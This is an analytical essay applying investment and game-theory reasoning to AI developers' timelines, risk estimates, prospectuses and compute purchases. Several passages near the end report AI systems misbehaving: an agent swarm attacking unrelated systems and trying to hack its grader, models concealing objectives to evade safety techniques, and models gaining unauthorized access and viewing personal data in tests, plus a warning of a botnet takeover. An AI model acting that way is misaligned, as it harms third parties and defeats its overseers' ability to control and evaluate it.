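Here *r* is the interest rate and *σ* measures how much the project's value typically swings in a year. If the interest rate is 4% and *σ* is 20%, *β* is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If *σ* is 30%, the firm should wait until the project is worth 2.8 times its cost. But if *σ* is 20% and waiting costs 8% of the project's value each year instead of 4%, the threshold under Pindyck's full formula is only 1.4 times the cost.

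Some firms do behave this way. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg, 2014) found that when uncertainty about future prices changed, oil companies in Texas adjusted their drilling by about as much as the theory prescribes. Ignoring the uncertainty would have cost them a significant amount of money.

Waiting stops being sensible when delay is expensive or no useful news is coming. Pindyck's examples of expensive delay are a patent about to expire and a market with room for only one firm, where a rival may enter first. A company that claims to be waiting should be able to say what news it is waiting for and how it would respond. Memorial Medical Center would have struggled to do that, because the event most likely to settle whether its switches were too low was a flood. Companies can often spend a little now to respond faster later, as the ferry company did when it bought drawings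 and permits.

When these conditions are met, option value excuses a firm for waiting, because someone weighing everyone's interests would also avoid building a factory that might soon be worth less than it cost. But the same reasoning can favor early action if inaction could cause permanent harm. It can also favor holding back a possibly dangerous AI model, because the developer can still release it next year, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. Waiting is worth more if the developer uses the time to learn whether the model is safe.

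### Buying before knowing demand

A firm that must order capacity in advance can expect high demand and still be right to order less than it expects to need. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951) analyzed how much stock to hold when demand is uncertain and running out carries a penalty. The simplest version is now called the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who buys papers each morning and can't return the unsold ones for full price.

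MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* derives the answer by asking whether to buy one more unit. Let *Cu* be the cost per unit of buying too little, which is usually the profit lost on a missed sale. Let *Co* be the cost per unit of buying too much, which is the purchase price minus whatever the leftover unit fetches. If *F* is the probability that demand won't reach the extra unit, buying that unit gains *Cu* with probability 1 − *F* and loses *Co* with probability *F*. It is worth buying as long as (1 − *F*) × *Cu* is greater than *F* × *Co*. The buyer should therefore stop when:

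*F* = *Cu* ÷ (*Cu* + *Co*)

If a unit of unmet demand and a unit of unsold capacity each cost the firm $50, it should buy enough for a 50% chance of meeting all demand, which is the median of its forecast. If unsold capacity could ruin the firm, and it therefore treats each surplus unit as costing $150, it should buy only enough for a 25% chance. For a bell-shaped forecast centered on 100 units, with a standard deviation of 40, that means ordering 73 units instead of 100.

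The difference can be much larger when a firm is unsure whether a boom will come at all. Suppose a company sees a 60% chance that demand will be 1,000 units next year and a 40% chance that it will be 100. If being a unit short and having a surplus unit each cost $50, every unit beyond the first 100 brings an average gain of $30 against an average loss of $20, so the company should buy all 1,000. If a surplus unit costs $150, the average loss rises to $60 and the company should buy only 100. That is a tenth of what it would need in the outcome it considers more likely, but it should not buy more unless the chance of a boom passes 75%. Amodei reasons similarly about compute, saying that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

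The rule can also justify buying far more than a firm expects to need. Arrow and his coauthors meant their analysis to cover nonprofits, reserve workers and standby equipment as well as goods on a shelf, so it applies to a hospital's backup power and spare nurses. If being one unit short costs a hospital $950 and one idle unit costs $50, it should prepare for the 95th percentile of demand. A hospital that prepares only for its median forecast spends too little, even if the forecast is perfectly accurate.

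The newsvendor rule justifies caution only as far as its cost estimates are accurate. Counting the risk of ruin as a flat $150 per surplus unit is a simplification, because the first few surplus units probably won't bankrupt anyone. A firm that can resell capacity, rent it out or place a second order later has less reason to hold back. The buyer may also be able to pass on part of the cost of buying too much. Epoch AI reports that Google and the chip company Broadcom have agreed to absorb some of the losses if Anthropic stops paying for computing capacity. Their agreement makes lenders more willing to finance that capacity, but Anthropic would still be in serious trouble if it couldn't pay.

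If a firm's estimates are right and include its customers' losses from a shortage, buying less than the forecast suggests is a good decision for everyone. A firm that leaves out those losses will buy too little from society's point of view, even if it follows the rule correctly.

### Harm that falls on other people

The risk of bankruptcy makes firms cautious about buying too much, but it can make them careless about disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once an accident is big enough to bankrupt it, a worse one costs it nothing more.

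Suppose a chemical company with $1 billion in assets runs a plant that has a 2% chance of an accident costing $10 billion. A $15 million safety system would halve that chance. The system is worth $100 million to society (1% of $10 billion) but only $10 million to the company (1% of the $1 billion it could lose), so the company doesn't buy it. The managers can fully believe the 2% figure and still make this choice.

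The company may also run a plant that does more harm than good on average. If the plant earns $100 million over the same period, its expected damage of $200 million exceeds its earnings. But the company's own expected loss is only $20 million, so it keeps the plant open.

Legal limits on damages, such as Louisiana's cap on malpractice claims, have the same effect. So does harm that courts can't easily trace to one company, like Exxon's contribution to global warming.

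The legal rule can change the result. The example so far assumes that the company must pay for any accident, whatever precautions it took. If courts instead held it liable only for carelessness, and counted the safety system as sufficient care, installing the system would remove the company's whole $20 million expected loss instead of half of it. The company would then spend the $15 million on it.

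Governments can also require firms to hold more assets or to buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyzes both remedies. Under the stricter liability rule, a company with more than $1.5 billion in assets would choose to buy the safety system. But an asset requirement may keep out small firms whose work is worth doing. Compulsory insurance improves safety if insurers can see how careful a firm is and set prices accordingly, but it weakens firms' incentive to be careful if insurers can't.

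This reason explains a firm's conduct but doesn't excuse it, because other people bear most of the loss. It also explains less than the arithmetic implies, because accidents drive away customers and staff, and managers may care about strangers or be among the victims. A company that says it gives weight to public safety can't justify its decision by its small share of the loss, because it has said that it counts other people's losses too. Liability wouldn't deter a company from risking human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue, so only their consciences and concern for their own survival would restrain the people running it.

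### When slowing down alone achieves little

A firm may want to prevent a catastrophe and still gain little by slowing down if its rivals don't. Suppose two firms are developing a dangerous technology worth $100 billion in profits, and each can race or slow down. If they make the same choice, they split the profits equally. If only one slows down, it gets $20 billion and the other gets $80 billion.

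The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both firms race, 9% if only one slows down and 2% if both do. A catastrophe would cost each firm $200 billion, including the value its owners and staff place on their own lives. Each firm's expected result is its profit minus the probability of catastrophe times $200 billion. If both race, each gets $50 billion in profit minus 10% of $200 billion, or $30 billion. The table gives one firm's expected result in billions of dollars.

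| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm races | 30 | 62 |
| Firm slows down | 2 | 46 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm does better by racing. The rival faces the same numbers, so both race and get $30 billion each, although each would get $46 billion if both slowed down. This is a collective action problem, and it can arise even when both firms believe the 10% figure and know what they want. AI developers' reasons for not slowing down alone often take this form.

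Changing how much the firms stand to lose changes the outcome:

| Each firm's loss from a catastrophe | If the rival races | If the rival slows down | Stable outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below $429 billion | Race | Race | Both race |
| $429 billion to $3 trillion | Race | Slow down | Both race, or both slow down |
| Above $3 trillion | Slow down | Slow down | Both slow down |

In the middle range, neither firm wants to race if the other slows down, so their problem is trust. With a loss of $1 trillion, a firm should slow down if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Credible promises, or inspections that let each firm see what the other is doing, could be enough to get both to slow down. At $200 billion, promises aren't enough because each firm would gain by breaking its own.

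At $200 billion, an enforced fine of more than $28 billion for racing could work, because it would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. Fast detection could also help. If each firm could see the other speed up and match it almost at once, neither could get $62 billion by racing while the other held back. Each would then be choosing between $30 billion if both raced and $46 billion if both slowed down.

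The cost of slowing down also depends on how much of its lead the firm would lose. If a firm that slowed down alone still got $45 billion and its rival got $55 billion, both firms slowing down would become a stable outcome even with a loss of $200 billion. In some of the patent-race models that Gilbert reviews, a firm far enough ahead can safely ease off because followers give up. In others, followers have a reason to spend more and catch up, especially when discovery is uncertain. A leader's claim that it can't afford to slow down therefore depends on how close its rivals are, which outsiders can sometimes check.

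### Does a race excuse the firms in it?

The two firms' calculations leave out losses to everyone else, so a reduction in risk that is too small to matter to a firm can still be well worth having. Suppose a catastrophe would also cost the rest of the world $10 trillion. If one firm slowed down alone, it would lose $28 billion and cut the risk by only one percentage point, but that cut would save the rest of the world $100 billion on average.

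A firm has a better excuse for continuing if slowing down would give the lead to a more reckless rival. If slowing down raised the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 11%, a firm that cared about the whole world would have a reason to stay in front. But this holds only if the firm is actually safer than its rivals, and every firm in a race has an interest in believing that it is.

Even a firm that would lose by slowing down alone should want a way for everyone to slow down. In the original example, each firm would gain $16 billion if both slowed down, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on negotiating an agreement, developing ways to check compliance, or lobbying for a rule that binds its rivals too. It might reasonably oppose a rule that was badly designed or left out a major competitor. But if it opposes every enforceable limit, including ones that would bind all its rivals,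 the race can't be its real reason for not slowing down.

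## What have AI developers forecast?

AI developers and their leaders have published many predictions about when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Few include an event, a date and a probability, and most of those that do are individuals' opinions.

### Anthropic's dates

Anthropic has predicted that by late 2026 or early 2027 AI systems will match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually, use the same computer interfaces as people, and be able to interact with the physical world. In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Patel raised this prediction with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei replied that the description came from his own essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He said his date of "2026, maybe 2027" was a hunch and that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. Anthropic seems to have adopted his guess without the margin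 of error he gives it.

In the same interview, Amodei gave roughly even odds of a "country of geniuses" within three years. He put the odds within ten years at 90% at one point and 95% or 99% at another. If the right figures are 50% and 90%, there is a 40% chance that it arrives between early 2029 and early 2036, so someone who believes those odds has to plan for a late arrival as well as an early one.

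The period the company forecast has begun and ends in a few months. In February, Amodei said that such systems clearly didn't exist yet, because "everyone in this room would know it" if they did. By September, he thought that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its next generation (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Part of the prediction has come true. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes models that operate computers, carry out research projects and are starting to push the boundaries of science. It is harder to say whether they match Nobel Prize winners, because the definition Patel quoted doesn't specify any fields or a test.

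Anthropic has also made a forecast with no date. In June 2026 it wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought Anthropic's evidence showed a helpful technology and not "a great leap". Three months later Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, which fits the June forecast, though almost any other start date would also have fit.

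### OpenAI's dates

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he preferred defining that goal to trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people). TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* describes the 2028 system as able to deliver larger research projects on its own. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was possibly less than a decade away.

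Altman's wording makes it hard to tell how confident OpenAI was. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him as saying "We think it is plausible" about both dates, but "plausible" could mean 30% or 80%.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the assessment. That's a fair complaint, but Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, had reported the "few days" test six months earlier, so OpenAI didn't invent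 the standard after seeing the results.

Much of the evidence in the announcement measures activity. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. They were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they had much more compute as well. There is less evidence about results. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Interns need help, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, but the claim is about tasks that take a few days, and these would take a person a day at most.

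OpenAI reports "strong progress" toward its 2028 goal of an AI researcher that delivers large projects alone. Such a researcher would have to do a lot of high-level planning, which still made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced in August.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk

Leaders at the other developers have been vaguer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. His co-founder Shane Legg told Patel in 2023 that there was a 50% chance of it by 2028. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", a phrase that gives no date.

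Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, made a specific forecast that was too early, and he has since pushed it back by more than a year. In April 2024, he said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within a year or two. In January 2026, he told the World Economic Forum that this might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen no later than 2027.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

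Amodei made two earlier predictions whose dates have passed. In one, from 2023, he told Patel that in three years people could talk to an AI for an hour and find it hard to distinguish from a generally well-educated human. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had happened, but he had assumed such a system would also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't. An accurate forecast of what AI can do may not help much in predicting how much money it will earn.

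In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He said in February 2026 that this had come true at Anthropic and many of its customers. In June Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems. That figure doesn't clearly confirm the prediction, though the two may measure different things, since engineers throw away some of the code that AI writes. Amodei calls the 90% mark "a very weak criterion" because people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer programmers.

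These predictions and OpenAI's intern forecast were roughly right about what AI would be able to do, while Musk's 2024 prediction was too optimistic. That is a decent record, but it isn't a fair sample, because executives and interviewers tend to bring up the forecasts they remember. Amodei's sense of the pace has also shifted. In February he told Patel that AI had advanced about as fast as he expected, within a year or two. In September CBS News ran a video whose title said he "didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress", alongside *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"* (2026).

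### How likely do they think a catastrophe is?

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading developers were therefore willing to call extinction a real possibility, but the statement gave no probability or date.

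Musk has since put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% to 20%, while Hassabis has said only that the risk isn't zero. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is the best known, though reports differ about what it measures. Nolan gives it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese summary of a June interview, gives it as the probability of a collapse of civilization, which billions of people might survive. Neither report gives a time frame.

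The most exact estimate comes from an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% "within the decade". He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The period is uncertain, because City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports it as the *next* decade, which would add about six years.

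Anthropic's official assessments are much less alarming. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the investment site Webull. It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. Hubinger's estimate is compatible with these ratings, which cover Anthropic's existing models. He agrees that current models pose little risk, but he worries about the later models that Anthropic and its rivals are trying to build, which would emerge from recursive self-improvement.

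In September, Amodei responded to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

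That window runs from March to September 2027. Even then, the warning will be hard to score, because Amodei predicted what such a swarm could do, not that one would do it. If nothing happens, he may have been wrong about the danger, or developers may have prevented it.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Amodei's essays treat AI as a test for the whole species. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people were about to gain "almost unimaginable power" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether their institutions were mature enough to use it. In its October prospectus, Anthropic presents many of the same dangers as threats to its business. It tells investors that if its models develop faster than its safety measures, the result could be "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". State of AI had predicted seven weeks earlier that AI's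 dangers would be restated as business risks in this way.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic raises existential risk "only in the passive voice" and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, was more direct, which supports the first complaint. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that concern about catastrophic or existential risk exists even "within our organization", which makes it sound like the view of some employees. The risk factors run to almost 70,000 words, more than four times as many as Meta used when it went public, so Anthropic had room to state the belief plainly.

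But Anthropic is quite frank with investors about the problems it already has. It discloses that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them looked at an individual's personal information. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Mowshowitz's criticism is therefore stronger when applied to extinction risk than to misbehavior by current models, which Anthropic has good reason to describe accurately under securities law.

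The essays and the prospectus differ most sharply on recursive self-improvement. In September Amodei wrote that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus a month later, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. Both statements could be sincere if Anthropic thinks that competition leaves it no choice. But a reader of the essay would think that Anthropic might give up recursive self-improvement, while an investor reading the prospectus would think that the company depends on it.

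When addressing investors, Anthropic describes AI's benefits in much grander terms than its dangers. *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that the company bet in a draft prospectus that AI would transform the economy more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet.

Anthropic's financial projections have been more cautious. In February, Patel pointed out that the company had told investors it planned to become profitable in 2028, just when powerful AI might arrive and make further investment most valuable. Amodei answered that profit in this industry depends mostly on predicting demand correctly, and that Anthropic could be profitable as early as 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. Mowshowitz calculates that it was profitable in the first half of 2026. The 2028 date was a guess about customer demand, so it doesn't show when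 Anthropic expected powerful AI.

### What OpenAI and SpaceX have disclosed

OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with its essays. Constantin (2026) reports in *'We now have an AI research intern'* that Altman said in September he had no timeline for selling shares to the public. The company's tone still varies from one statement to another. In the post announcing its research intern, OpenAI admitted that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. Pachocki wrote the same day that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. Three weeks later, at a conference for software developers, Altman's main message was simply that OpenAI now had the intern.

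SpaceX's prospectus is closer to an ordinary company's. It warns investors that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot, Grok, could produce explicit images or misinformation and damage the company's reputation. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in a filing of this kind. This suggests that SpaceX's prospectus doesn't go that far, despite the 10% to 20% estimate Musk has given in interviews.

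### Which forecasts can be compared with a budget?

Of the main forecasts, only Amodei's "country of geniuses" and Hubinger's estimate have both a date and numerical odds.

| Forecast | Date | Odds | Can it be compared with a budget? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: AI that matches Nobel Prize winners | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None | Only roughly |
| Amodei: "country of geniuses" | By early 2029 | About 50% | Yes, after allowing for a delay before revenue |
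| OpenAI: automated researcher | March 2028 | "Plausible" | Yes, for research hiring and compute |
| Amodei: a swarm that could seize the internet | March to September 2027 | None | Yes, for security, though without odds |
| Hubinger: AI kills everyone | Within the decade | Above 10% | Yes, if the company shares his view |
| Amodei: AI destroys humanity or civilization | None | 10–25% | Only roughly |
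| Anthropic's prospectus: existential risk | None | None | No |

Amodei said that trillions of dollars in revenue could follow the "country of geniuses" by one or two years, or at a stretch by five. If the geniuses take one to three years to arrive, that revenue could come anytime from early 2028 to early 2034. He thinks the late end is unlikely and expects trillions before 2030. Still, the possible delay may make it sensible to buy less compute than the geniuses' arrival date alone would suggest.

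Amodei's hunches matter more than most chief executives' because, after the share sale, a company he owns with his six co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions, though a separate trust can choose most of the board. But Anthropic doesn't base its compute purchases on his hunch, because being wrong by a year could bankrupt the company. It relies instead on a set of revenue scenarios, which Amodei said it had thought through carefully and which outsiders haven't seen.

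OpenAI's dates are closer to an organization's own forecast, since Altman called the two goals the "core thrust of our research program". But they are still goals, and managers sometimes make people work faster by setting deadlines they expect to miss. Legg's, Hassabis's and Musk's dates are personal opinions unless their companies' planning documents show otherwise.

Hubinger doesn't set Anthropic's budget, so his 10% forecast isn't necessarily the company's. His remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is better evidence about the company, because he leads the research that such a plan would depend on.

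## Does their compute spending match their timelines?

Developers have to order compute one to two years before they can use it, so the amount they order depends on how much AI they expect to sell later. Amodei's "country of geniuses" forecast is the easiest to check, because Patel questioned him closely about it in February 2026 and Anthropic has since told investors what it has agreed to buy.

Two months before that interview, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, Amodei had said that Anthropic was buying carefully while unnamed rivals were "YOLOing", or betting everything on the best outcome. Patel couldn't reconcile this caution with Amodei's timeline. He argued that AI that could do everything a Nobel Prize winner does would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so a company that expected it within three years should want the biggest data center it could get. He thought caution made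 sense only for someone who expected slower progress.

### Why Anthropic didn't buy more

Amodei answered by citing Anthropic's own growth. Its annualized revenue had risen about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. To be ready for that, Anthropic would have had to commit in early 2026 to about $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, the company would go bankrupt. Fivefold annual growth would produce only $250 billion of revenue against a $1 trillion bill.

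He was less sure about customers than about the technology. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, takes minutes to set up, but large companies adopt such products months later than startups because their lawyers and security staff have to approve them first. He therefore planned for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn some customers away.

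Patel replied that geniuses don't need customers, because they could start their own companies or work on improving AI if a bank or drug company wouldn't hire them. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor had $1 trillion, and Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first. Amodei also thought that extra research compute has diminishing returns, and that nobody could manufacture $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027.

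Patel's point about customers is a good one, but the delay remains because even a company run by AI would need factories, regulators' approval and buyers. Research progress alone also doesn't give Anthropic the money to pay its cloud bill.

Patel then pointed out that even a three-year timeline implied buying an enormous amount of compute by 2029. Amodei said the industry as a whole was doing that. By his rough figures, it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and this would triple each year to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. Each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

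Amodei's figure for 2026 looks about right. Axios puts the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at nearly $700 billion this year. His annual cost per gigawatt adds up to $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, so that spending would buy 9 to 14 gigawatts. The tripling is more doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), those companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, or grown about 60% a year. If that rate continues, their 2029 budgets will buy roughly 40 to 55 gigawatts instead of 300. The true figure may be higher, because their AI spending has probably grown faster than their total capital spending. Still, the industry's spending doesn't yet show that it is buying as much compute as Amodei's timeline calls for.

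Patel eventually agreed that Anthropic's purchases were sensible, but said this was because the geniuses were a long way off. Amodei's position seemed to him compatible with the view that AI is ten years from generating trillions of dollars, but Amodei replied, "That's just not my view."

### What beliefs would justify these purchases?

At the DealBook Summit, Amodei said Anthropic wants to buy an amount of compute that it could pay for even in its 10th percentile scenario, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. There is only a 10% chance that the company does worse than in that scenario.

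We can use the newsvendor rule to check how cautious this is. In February Amodei sketched a simplified developer that spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half trains new models, and half serves customers who pay $150 billion. An extra dollar of compute that customers use therefore brings in $3, a profit of $2, while an unused dollar of compute loses $1. Under the newsvendor rule, the developer should buy enough compute for a 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%, chance of meeting all demand. That is more compute than it would need in its median forecast, so ordinary profits and losses can't explain Anthropic's caution, though the risk of bankruptcy might.

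The 10th percentile rule is also less cautious than it sounds. Ignoring staff and other costs, the simplified developer needs $100 billion in revenue to pay its $100 billion compute bill, but that compute can serve $150 billion of demand. High profit margins therefore let it prepare for 1.5 times as much business as it would get in a bad year.

In December 2025 Amodei thought Anthropic's 2026 revenue could be anywhere from $20 billion to $50 billion, according to *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*. He considered extrapolating to $100 billion but said, "I don't believe that." He didn't give probabilities, but suppose he saw a 10% chance of less than $20 billion and a 10% chance of more than $50 billion. If revenue follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is about $32 billion. Under its rule, Anthropic could buy $20 billion of compute, enough to serve $30 billion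 of revenue, which is close to the median. A company that buys only that much is acting as if each dollar of unused compute costs it about $2.50 instead of $1, a fairly modest allowance for the risk of ruin.

Suppose Anthropic could start 2028 with either $300 billion or $1 trillion of compute a year. If all of the extra compute were for customers, buying it would be profitable on average as long as the chance of enough demand was above one in three. If half of the extra compute went to training, as in Amodei's sketch, the chance would have to be above two in three.

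Amodei's timeline implies a probability well below both figures. If revenue follows the geniuses by a year, $1 trillion of revenue at the end of 2027 requires the geniuses by the end of 2026. He gave them a 50% chance of arriving within three years, and spreading that evenly gives about a 15% chance by the end of 2026. Someone who fully shares his timeline should therefore have declined to buy the $1 trillion of compute, even before counting the risk of bankruptcy.

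The case for buying a lot of compute for 2030 is much stronger. The same method, applied to Amodei's 90% odds for ten years, gives the geniuses about a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. Amodei expects the industry to earn trillions before 2030, which doesn't fit well with those odds unless he thinks the money will come without the geniuses or almost as soon as they arrive. But Anthropic doesn't have to order most of its compute for 2030 until about 2028, when it will know much more.

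### Demand came in above the forecast

Anthropic's revenue has grown more slowly than tenfold a year but much faster than Amodei expected.

| Annualized revenue | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Amodei's range for 2026, given in December 2025 | $20–50 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $68 billion |
| October 31, 2026 | $81 billion |
| What tenfold growth would give at the end of 2026 | $100 billion |

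The July figure comes from a press report cited by Josh You and Lynette Bye in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Early reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and Anthropic later told investors it was $16.956 billion. The October number comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic calculates it by extrapolating about a month of sales to a full year, using internal data that no outsider has verified, so it is less reliable than a quarter's actual revenue.

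Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The analyst Henry Blodget calculated in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (2026) that the company barely grew between July and September. The October figure suggests growth then resumed. If revenue keeps rising as it did from the end of July to the end of October, it will reach about $94 billion at the end of December, just short of tenfold growth for the year. Amodei guessed in February that the growth curve would bend "somewhat" in 2026, and so far it has bent only slightly.

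Under the probabilities assumed above for his December range, the chance of reaching $81 billion was less than 1%. So Anthropic bought too little compute mainly because its forecast was too low, and less because it was cautious in acting on that forecast.

Anthropic made up for its shortage of compute by renting more at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic hasn't published how much more, but *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that short-term prices have risen more than 40% since February and that the leading developers probably pay more than this suggests. If Anthropic paid 40% extra, the shortage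 cost it about $1.4 billion that quarter, and without that cost its $567 million operating loss would have been a profit of almost $900 million.

That is a lot of money, but it is far better than bankruptcy, and being able to rent late is a good reason to order less in advance. If a company can always find extra compute at a 40% premium, each dollar of compute it is short costs it 40 cents instead of $2 in lost profit. Under the newsvendor rule, it should then order enough for a 29% chance of meeting all demand and rent the rest when it needs it. But this works only if there is extra compute to rent. Epoch AI's researchers find that demand for AI models' output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so a company that relies on late rentals may pay much more next time or find nothing to rent.

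Lack of compute probably wasn't the only reason for the slower summer. Mowshowitz points to customers' dislike of several new Claude models and to strong competition from OpenAI. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

### How much of the $900 billion is binding?

Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank in its October prospectus. Readers added up the parts, and Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion. Anthropic later published a total of $895.4 billion, then raised it to $900.9 billion on November 10. Nearly all of that is for compute and the infrastructure to run it.

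The total covers almost two decades:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

At least 31% of the total is firmly binding. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion even if it leaves the capacity unused. Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity, so a data center that opens late delays the payments. Some of the other contracts also have minimum payments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can mostly use less or leave with little or no notice.

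These commitments don't represent a sharp slowdown in buying. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Another year of fourfold growth would bring spending for the 12 months from October 2026 to about $100 billion. Anthropic has already committed to about 70% of that, and it can rent more.

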